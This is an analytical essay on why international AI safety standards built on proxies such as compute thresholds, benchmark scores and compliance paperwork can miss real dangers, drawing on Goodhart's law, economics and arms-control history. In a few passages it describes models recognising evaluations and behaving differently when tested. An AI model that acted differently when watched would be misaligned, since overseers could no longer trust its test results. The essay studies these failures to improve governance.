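# Internationally agreed AI safety standards that target the wrong risks

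## What it means for a safety standard to target the wrong risk

An AI safety standard is an agreed rule or method, binding or voluntary, that sets out what developers must measure, do or report. Governments and companies are working towards common standards for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers the large dangers at issue, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

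None of these dangers can be measured directly, so whoever drafts a standard has to pick a measurable proxy for them, such as the computation used to build a model, a test score, or a completed risk report. A standard targets the wrong risk when developers can meet it in full while the danger that prompted it stays the same or grows.

### Forms of agreement

The forms of international agreement on AI differ in who makes them and whether anyone can enforce them. The United Nations Environment Programme describes a treaty as a written agreement between states that have decided to bind themselves under international law. Some treaties are framework conventions, in which states first agree on general aims and settle the detailed duties later, as they did on climate change. A law comes from a single jurisdiction but can affect developers elsewhere. For example, the European Union's AI Act keeps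 non-compliant systems out of the EU market wherever their developers are based.

"Technical standard" has a narrower meaning. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical and technical terms, defines a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Most such documents are voluntary, but *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that they can become binding when policymakers cite them in regulation. The broad sense of "standard" used for AI safety is closer to what HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a Croatian standards glossary, calls a "normative document", a category that also includes technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations.

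A voluntary commitment is a promise that carries no legal penalty of its own. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risk as their models improve, according to Bengio and colleagues. In many of these promises, the company commits to adding a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability.

Shared testing guidance requires even less. In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first such document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as a way to support third-party evaluators and make their results easier to compare. The guidance does not require anyone to test anything, and it sets no pass mark because interpreting results is outside its scope.

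As of early December 2026, no binding international standard for frontier models appears to exist. A Council of Europe convention on AI is legally binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Why negotiators look for something to count

A state that suspects a rival of cheating wants verification, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Their report shows how the need for verification shapes a rule before anyone signs it. They suggest that countries might ideally restrict dangerous development unless an international body had approved a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They judged that goal too hard to discuss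 given the field's current understanding of AI safety, so they used a limit on computation as a proxy. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras, but they have no comparable procedure for finding out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The case for such thresholds is that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and that compute comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, which makes it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes from earlier work. *Verifying International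 Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can account for compute less intrusively than for electrical power or algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies they cover.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. Whether a model is judged dangerous then depends on what that examination involves. A simple cap on training compute has no second step, and a proxy that is good enough for a filter may be too weak for a cap. Proposers also disagree on where to set the threshold. The main thresholds in the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

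The second proxy is the evaluation result. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and a benchmark is a fixed, scored evaluation. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. NAAIMES warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards what a machine can easily score, at the expense of what they wanted to know. Agreement also tends to begin with the more tractable tests, as the network's first document illustrates. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and explicitly leaves out tests of AI agents carrying out long tasks, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, adversarial attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. The network intends to turn to agents next.

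The third is compliance documents, such as risk assessments, emergency procedures, safety frameworks and audit reports. Nuclear power and other hazardous industries use similar documents, and their inspectors also interview staff to judge whether safety really has priority. Auditors check whether an organisation conforms to the relevant standards and policies. They can establish that a company has a procedure and follows it without examining whether the procedure lowers the risk.

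### Where a model's abilities come from

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a developer feeds a model an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts that data better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track it by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of this stage.

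Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the software can check answers automatically, so developers can run this training on a large scale.

Inference is the use of a trained model. A model that works through intermediate steps before answering uses more computation and often does better. Inference scaling means improving a trained model's results by letting it compute longer in this way.

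Two other routes to capability, algorithmic efficiency and distillation, also matter for any rule about compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as methods improve. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because it needs a stronger model to copy, it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads existing abilities easily. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

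### Three ways to miss

A proxy may never have matched the danger. Scholefield and colleagues recount the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a biology quiz probably can't help someone build a bioweapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either, because answering questions is a small part of the work. A mismatched test can also hide a danger. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. More frequent testing would not have revealed the problem, because the benchmarks measured something else.

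In other cases, a proxy matches the risk well at first but less well over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of pretraining compute, which early rules relied on before reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use (inference) grew in relative importance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, rising algorithmic efficiency and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model using typically less than 1 per cent of its pretraining compute. The rules have been slow to adapt, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute-threshold regimes it compared attaches an obligation to inference. Developers can weaken the proxy without trying to evade the rules, by adopting better methods.

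The rule itself can also break the match by changing behaviour. Scher and Thiergart expect that, without restrictions, very large training runs would take place in a few large data centres, where inspectors could find them easily. Once an agreement prohibited such runs, a state that wanted to cheat would have reason to spread the work over many small sites, making it harder to detect. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques for reaching frontier capability below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. All four also have ordinary commercial uses, so the existence of a technique is poor evidence that anyone adopted it to avoid a rule. To show that, a researcher would need to know what developers would have done without the rule, or at least to see developers cluster just below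 the threshold.

The remedy depends on why the standard targets the wrong risk. A proxy that never tracked the risk needs to be replaced. One that no longer tracks it may only need a new threshold, if the parties can agree on one in time. If the rule has changed behaviour, a new threshold may change it again, so the parties have to broaden what they monitor.

### False assurance, slow revision and displacement

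False assurance is more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence behind its approval supports. Slow revision is the delay between when a proxy stops tracking the danger and when the parties change the rule. Displacement is a shift of effort or risk from what a rule limits to what it doesn't.

An invented case shows all three. Twenty states want to reduce the risk of chemical weapons. They agree that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute must take a written chemistry exam, that a low score earns a safety certificate, and that they will review the rule after five years. A health ministry buys a certified model, connects it to its purchasing system and drops its own checks. The certificate gives the ministry false assurance, because the exam never covered what the model does when it can place orders. Two years later, better methods allow developers to build equally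 capable models with a third of the compute. These models fall below the threshold, and because revision is slow, no examiner sees them until the review in year five. Meanwhile, a company that dislikes the wait for an exam date trains its next model just under the threshold and lets it compute ten times longer on each question. The model is as good at chemistry as a larger one, so the risk has been displaced to a model the rule does not cover.

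Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make the ministry's position worse. If a model behaves differently during tests, its certificate may give the buyer little information about how it behaves in use.

### Compared with what?

None of this settles whether the twenty states were wrong to sign. Without the agreement, no examiner would have seen any model, even a large one that answered every dangerous question, but the ministry might have kept its own checks. Whether the standard is better than nothing depends on how much danger it catches and how much care people drop because of it, and we can't learn either from a list of what the exam missed. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

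The other comparison is with a better standard that is also feasible. The states could have tested the model with access to a purchasing system, reviewed the rule every year, or examined smaller models too. Each change would require more test development, negotiation or inspectors' time, and a rule that the main states will not sign, or that nobody can verify, is not a real alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Scholefield and colleagues call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect" and would add audits of models, security and governance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also prefers compute to evaluations as the main trigger, arguing that evaluations cannot account for every risk, but says regulators should be able to revise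 the threshold quickly. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of this disagreement is about how quickly compute becomes a worse proxy for risk, and whether regulators can update the thresholds fast enough.

### What the evidence can show

No binding international standard for frontier models exists yet, so the evidence comes from parts of such a standard, from proposals and from precedents in other fields. Theory can identify the conditions under which a measure fails to track a danger, but not how often those conditions hold. Historical cases show that negotiators have measured the wrong thing before and what followed, though AI may change faster than ships or chemicals did. The texts of declarations and laws show which duties the parties wrote down, but little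 about their conduct. Researchers can measure how closely training compute has tracked capability among known models, but capability is not the same as harm. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, such as the effect of a model recognising a test, but their settings are artificial. Compliance records show what companies filed and, more rarely, what they did. Timelines of past revisions give a rough idea of how long the next one will take, though political urgency could shorten it. Scenario exercises can reveal a route to failure that nobody had considered, but they cannot show how probable it is.

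## Theory: why a shared measure can come apart from danger

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives this as the origin of Goodhart's law. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Every safety standard turns some measure into a target, so if this version always held, no standard could work. Theorists have tried to work out when measures fail, how badly, and why.

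*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models a regulator who wants a high value of some goal G but can observe only a proxy M. The regulator picks a cut-off c and permits anything with an M of at least c. For an AI standard, G would be how safe a model is and M its score on a safety test. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting or acting on the basis of M destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. Manheim and Garrabrant call the four variants of this effect regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

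### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If a hundred developers submit models to a safety test and the regulator certifies the five with the highest scores, those five are probably safer than average, but they also had some luck with the questions, so their scores overstate their safety. If true safety and noise are normally distributed and vary equally from model to model, the best estimate is that a model scoring ten points above average is only five points safer than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, and *Embedded Agency* describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can adjust for the noise.

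Extremal failure happens outside the range in which anyone has checked the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage in the worst storms. An AI standard that relies on a written biology exam could fail in the same way. While models score between 30 and 80 per cent, a higher score may well indicate a more dangerous model. Once developers have pushed every leading model to 98 per cent, the exam can't distinguish a model with a good student's knowledge from one that surpasses specialists. Such saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

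The harm from selecting hard on a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. If huge errors almost never happen, the models with the highest scores are still mostly good ones, but with a long tail, the highest scores may come mainly from models that the test has badly misjudged. In a safety standard, a modest pass mark that most careful developers clear anyway puts little pressure on the test, whereas a rule that awards a large government contract to the top scorer puts a lot on it.

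Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will make a measure stop tracking its goal. They write about the objectives that developers train models to satisfy, and they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. If their argument also applies to test scores, negotiators can't calculate beforehand how much pressure to score well is safe. Negotiators could still keep a second test that doesn't affect anyone's approval and check whether the two sets of results diverge.

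Causal failure begins with the regulator's own intervention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when models are optimised hard against an automated judge, illustrates it with the length of answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but someone who selects for length will then get longer answers of the same quality. The length of risk reports could mislead regulators in the same way. Perhaps careful developers file longer reports because they have investigated more. If a government notices this and makes every developer complete a 200-page template, careless developers will file long reports too, and the government will no longer be able to use length to tell who was careful. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly.

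Adversarial failure requires another party with different aims. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a standard gave faster approval to developers that had reported and fixed many security flaws, a developer could leave easy flaws in an early version and collect credit for fixing them. Even without a bounty, an adversary can exploit a proxy if it knows which one the regulator will use. For example, a developer might train twenty versions of a model and submit the most profitable one that passes, even if it passes for reasons unrelated to safety. The model itself could also become the adversary if it is aware that it is being evaluated.

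Manheim and Garrabrant's categories overlap, and not everyone accepts their boundaries. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Ulurmak and Kurban call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", since a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism behind it. This matters for a standard because the remedy depends on the mechanism. A longer test will help if scores stop predicting harm because the test is noisy, but a longer test drawn from the same questions will make little difference if the cause is that developers have trained their models on those questions.

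### When measured work crowds out unmeasured work

Safety can also fall when a developer follows the rule exactly and in good faith. The standard explanation comes from labour economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an employer who hires someone to do several tasks, or one task with several aspects, when only some of the results are easy to measure. Their example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

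In the model, the worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured output. When there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best bonus rate is:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other more burdensome to the worker. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker puts more effort into it, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement.

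The bottom of the fraction contains an older argument for weak bonuses, that a noisy measure makes a worker's pay depend on luck. The top contains the new argument. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should cut the bonus more when the unmeasured task is more valuable. The best bonus can be negative even when the measured task is useful. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. For an AI standard, the corresponding question is whether the work it requires, such as building a test laboratory, also helps a developer deal with dangers the standard leaves out.

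Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. If effort on one can replace effort on the other hour for hour, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes the builder will do some careful work for a fixed fee. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be safety work it does out of conviction or concern for its reputation. A rule can't displace such work at a company that wouldn't have done any without the rule.

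A standard's effect on safety can depend heavily on where the effort to meet it comes from, as an invented example shows. A developer has 10 units of safety effort a year and divides them between risks that a standard will measure (m) and risks that it won't (u). Its safety is √m + 2√u. The square roots mean that each further unit spent on the same kind of risk helps less than the one before, and the 2 makes effort on the unmeasured risks more valuable. Safety is highest when one more unit would add the same amount on either side. That happens when u is four times m, so the developer chooses m = 2 and u = 8. A new standard then requires m = 8.

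| Situation | m | u | Total effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Rule, budget fixed | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5.66 |
| Rule, budget grows by a quarter | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 7.07 |
| Rule, budget grows to 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8.49 |

With a fixed budget, a regulator who can see only m records a fourfold increase in safety effort while safety falls by a fifth. If the company instead finds the extra six units elsewhere and keeps its other safety work unchanged, the same rule makes it considerably safer. Safety breaks even at a budget of 12.5.

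The example makes the situation without a rule look too good, because it assumes that the developer was already dividing a reasonable budget sensibly. A developer that spent only 1 unit on safety could reach 2.24 at most. The rule would raise that to 2.83, even if the developer spent nothing on unmeasured risks. A single standard could therefore improve safety at the worst companies and reduce it at the most careful ones, and its overall effect would depend on which companies build the most dangerous models.

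Field evidence suggests that this kind of reallocation occurs. Hong, Hossain and colleagues, in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, followed 126 workers in a group of Chinese factories and found that a bonus for quantity led them to sacrifice quality, which earned no bonus. Organisations can respond similarly to publicity. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied a policy of publishing nursing homes' scores on certain measures of quality. The published scores improved and the unpublished ones deteriorated. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have moved effort from the unpublished aspects of care to the published ones, as in the second row of the table.

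A distorted measure may still be useful for comparison. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes improved markedly for an inspection and lost nearly all of the improvement as soon as it ended, so the ratings could hardly reflect everyday care. Even so, patients admitted to higher-rated homes were less likely to die. Inspections of AI developers might likewise identify the safer companies without showing that any of them was safe enough, which is what a certificate usually claims.

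Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for an employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A standard could copy this by requiring developers to fund exploratory safety research separately from compliance testing. An inspector could confirm that a company had spent the money, but judging the research would be much harder.

### What a pass is worth

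Even if a standard doesn't change how developers behave, it may affect how much the public trusts their models. Suppose 100 models are awaiting approval and 10 of them are dangerous. A safety test passes 60 per cent of the dangerous models and 95 per cent of the safe ones (these rates are invented, and real ones would have to be measured by experiment). On average, 6 dangerous and 85.5 safe models pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passed model is dangerous is 6 divided by 91.5, or 6.6 per cent.

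The chance was 10 per cent before the test. A pass therefore gives a buyer reason to trust the model only a little more. A hospital that treats the pass as near-proof of safety and stops supervising the model has false assurance.

Whether the test does more harm than good depends on how people respond. Exposure here means how widely people use a model and how much they allow it to do. Suppose that the harm from a dangerous model rises in proportion to its exposure. Without a test, all 10 dangerous models are in use and cause 10 units of harm. If developers withdraw every model that fails the test, only 6 remain in use, causing 6 units of harm at the same exposure. The test then increases total harm only if approval raises exposure to the passed models by more than two-thirds. If users merely switched from the withdrawn models to approved ones, exposure would rise by about 9 per cent, far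 too little to cancel the benefit.

The break-even point depends only on the share of dangerous models that the test misses, not on how many there are. If the test misses 20 per cent, exposure would have to grow fivefold before the test did net harm. If it misses 90 per cent, an 11 per cent increase would be enough. A weak test is therefore risky mainly where people rely on its results.

Two of the assumptions are particularly important. The first is that models that fail the test are withdrawn. If developers can release them anyway, as could happen under a voluntary scheme, and people use them as much as before, the test removes no danger and any extra use of the models that passed is a net loss. The second is that harm grows in proportion to exposure. This is plausible for a model that makes serious mistakes when people give it control over purchasing or equipment. It is less plausible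 for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because one determined user may be enough, and that person would probably seek out the model whether or not it had a certificate. In that case, withdrawing 4 of the 10 dangerous models is valuable and the public's confidence in the other 6 matters less.

### Do people use up the safety they gain?

Economists have debated since the 1970s whether protection makes people less careful, mostly using evidence from cars. They call this reduced care offsetting behaviour or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who published an influential study in 1975. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding that the first American car safety regulations, in 1966, caused more accidents but made them less harmful, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged.

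In theory, this happens because drivers want to arrive soon as well as safely. A device that makes a crash less harmful also makes driving fast less dangerous, and a driver may take the benefit as safety, speed or a mixture. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, express this in equations for accident risk and choice of speed. Combining them gives a net effect of β₁ + β₂β₃, where β₁ is an airbag's effect at a given speed, β₂ is the risk that speed adds and β₃ is the additional speed the airbag encourages. Theory alone doesn't determine whether the total is positive or negative, and a driver could even end up less safe than before.

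Winston and colleagues then followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, several hundred of whom changed to a car with airbags or antilock brakes in that period. Following individuals helped them separate the effect of the devices from the tendency of careful drivers to choose them, which earlier studies could not do. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire the devices, but that the devices had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker journeys. The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence for this conclusion, because they had no measurements of speed and only 32 of the accidents in their original sample involved even a possible injury, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

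Research on seat belts points to a smaller offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths, although by much less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced those results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belts made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but the main estimates showed no such rise. When states were weighted by population, however, three of four versions of the analysis did show a rise in states that had strengthened an existing law.

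Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Peltzman now describes his 1975 study as "a primitive piece of work" and says that critics accept the basic theory and dispute the size of the response in particular cases. On the evidence from cars, some people probably do become less careful, but a complete offset looks unusual.

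A pandemic study offers a closer parallel to a public safety standard. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that people's behaviour was generally unrelated to whether they had been vaccinated themselves, but that they took more risks when vaccination rates in the wider population were rising. If AI users respond the same way, news that governments have agreed on a safety standard could make them less careful even with untested models. The calculation in the previous section leaves out that possibility.

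Cars are an imperfect guide for another reason. Drivers who speed endanger themselves and can see how fast they are going. An organisation that stops supervising an AI system may impose most of the risk on other people, and may be unable to tell that the risk has grown. Both differences suggest a larger offset than on the roads. However, exposure to AI is also growing for reasons unrelated to safety approval, such as price and usefulness, so if use doubled after a standard came into force, a researcher could not attribute all of the increase to the standard.

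### Ten tests or one

Under an international standard, every country may make the same mistake, a risk that a national standard doesn't carry. Suppose ten countries each have their own safety test, and each test misses a dangerous model 60 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss the same dangerous model is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent. If the countries all use one test of the same quality, the chance is 60 per cent.

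This comparison depends heavily on how governments respond to a warning. The 0.6 per cent figure matters only if one country's warning leads all ten to stop the model, and not if each country acts only on its own result.

| Outcome for a dangerous model | Ten independent tests | One common test |
|---|---|---|
| On sale somewhere, if any one warning stops it everywhere | 0.6% | 60% |
| On sale somewhere, if each country acts alone | 99.99% | 60% |
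| Average number of countries selling it, if each acts alone | 6 | 6 |

When countries act alone, separate tests make it almost certain that a dangerous model will go on sale somewhere. This may be tolerable if the danger stays within borders, as with bad medical advice, and separate tests at least avoid exposing all ten countries at once. The common test is better for a danger that crosses borders, such as a model that helps to design a virus.

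Acting on any single warning would also stop many safe models. If each test wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models, as in the earlier example, ten independent tests will together stop 40 per cent of them. Governments would face strong pressure to ignore lone warnings or to require two or three before acting, which would reduce the protection.

Independence is the weakest of the assumptions. Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from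 the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable by itself, but multiple versions failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

National safety institutes would probably share blind spots too, since their staff read the same research and often use the same benchmarks. Suppose that half of the dangerous models in the example are dangerous in a way that no current test can detect, and that each test misses 20 per cent of the others. The average miss rate is still 60 per cent, but the chance that all ten tests miss a dangerous model rises from 0.6 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is only slightly better than the 60 per cent for a single test.

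Separate tests protect against shared error only when they look for different things. In a related debate about banking, Goodhart and Wagner (2012) argue in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that international capital rules ignore the danger of large banks becoming too alike. For AI, useful diversity might mean that one country tests how much a model helps novices in a laboratory while another tests how it behaves when it runs unattended for a week.

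### What common and partial rules can add

One argument for a common test is that few people know how to build a good one. If ten governments each hire a tenth of the available specialists, they may end up with ten poor tests. In the example with undetectable dangers, a common test would outperform the ten separate tests combined once pooled expertise brought its miss rate below 50 per cent. If the separate tests were independent, the common test would need a miss rate below 0.6 per cent, which is implausible. So the case for pooling is strongest where national tests would have made the same mistakes anyway.

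A common method can also make warnings more persuasive. Ulurmak and Kurban found that organisations testing AI models use different procedures, assumptions about attackers and numbers of attempts, which makes their results hard to compare. If a government receives an alarming result from abroad and doesn't recognise the method, it has an easy excuse to do nothing. The calculation favouring ten separate tests is based on the assumption that every country would act on any one warning, and countries may need to agree on some methods before they will.

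Countries can combine a common test with independent national ones. On the original assumptions, one common test and three national ones would miss a dangerous model 13 per cent of the time. *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes a procedure for banking that could support such a mixture. A country could depart from the common rules after a review by its peers, who would then monitor the effects and withdraw permission if the departure increased the risk to the whole system. An AI agreement with a similar procedure would let a country try a different test and give the others a reason to study the results.

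The case for partial rules rests more on their long-term effects. A rule that covers only the measurable risks still requires someone to hire inspectors, secure access to models and establish a habit of reporting. Once those exist, the parties can add risks that nobody could measure at the start, as they might under a framework convention. In the developer example, a rule with a fixed budget reduces safety by 1.41 a year compared with no rule, and the same rule with a budget of 16 raises it by 1.41. If safety in one year can make up for its absence in another, a rule that reduces safety for three years and raises it for ten is worth having.

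That condition may not hold. Better safety in the eighth year would not undo a severe accident in the second. The improvement might also never come, because an agency develops its staff and procedures around what it already measures, and companies that have paid to comply have reason to resist a change. The institution-building argument is therefore most convincing for an agreement that sets a date for widening its tests and gives its inspectors access to more information than the first tests require.

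## Historical cases: treaties and technical standards that measured the wrong thing

Governments had to choose proxies for hard-to-measure dangers long before AI. The SALT I missile agreement, nuclear inspections in Iraq, the Basel rules on bank capital and European tests of diesel cars all relied on measures that missed much of the danger, and governments later fixed all four. How much of the harm came from the standard itself differs from case to case.

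### SALT I: launchers stayed level while warheads multiplied

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Arms controllers worried that if one side could destroy most of the other's missiles in a surprise attack, both would have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. It counted launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. The text, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, barred both sides from starting new fixed silos for five years and capped submarine launchers, but let them modernise the missiles inside. Launchers suited the negotiators because satellites could count them. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* describes extensive earlier research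 into verifying an agreement without sending anyone onto the other side's territory.

Counting launchers was a fair way to count warheads while each missile carried only one. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) changed that by allowing a single missile to send warheads to several separate targets. The SALT I agreement did not address warhead numbers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, and it did not cover bombers.

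*US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris, Arkin and Cochran) estimates both arsenals year by year. The following totals are the sums of its figures for land-based and submarine missiles.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
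| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |

The number of American launchers did not change between 1970 and 1977, but the average number of warheads per missile rose from 1.1 to 4.1. With bombers included, the American total rose from 4,960 warheads in 1970 to 7,601 in 1972 and 10,580 in 1977. The Soviet total rose from 2,573 in 1972 to 7,480 in 1980. The Pentagon published lower figures, such as 5,700 American warheads in mid-1972 and 8,400 in September 1977, but they show a similar increase.

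The new warheads also made a first strike more tempting. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains that accurate MIRVs favour the attacker, who can use a few missiles to destroy many of the other side's missiles and all the warheads on them.

Correcting this took more than twenty years. In 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed to a limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs each, which still left the warheads uncounted. A 1990 newspaper report cited in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) described START as the first treaty to limit warhead numbers. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), START I entered into force in 1994 and allowed each side to inspect the other's sites, sometimes at short notice. Inspectors had to check warheads on the ground because satellites could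 only count silos.

The number of warheads was also an imperfect guide to the danger. In the late 1970s many American analysts feared a "window of vulnerability", in which the growing Soviet force could destroy nearly all of America's land-based missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked this against Soviet archives. American intelligence had assumed that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Soviet planners put the figure at 350 to 400 metres, a difference that matters a great deal against a hardened silo. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence thought it had a decade earlier. Combined with the wrong estimate of accuracy, the warhead count overstated the danger that the launcher count had understated.

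### Did the agreement cause the build-up?

The United States deployed missiles with MIRVs before SALT I was signed, which makes it hard to accept in full Kieninger's argument that SALT I spurred the arms race. By Kieninger's own account, President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965, and the first test took place in August 1968. The first land-based missiles with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine carrying them went on patrol in March 1971. By the end of that year, five months before the signing, American missiles carried 3,108 warheads.

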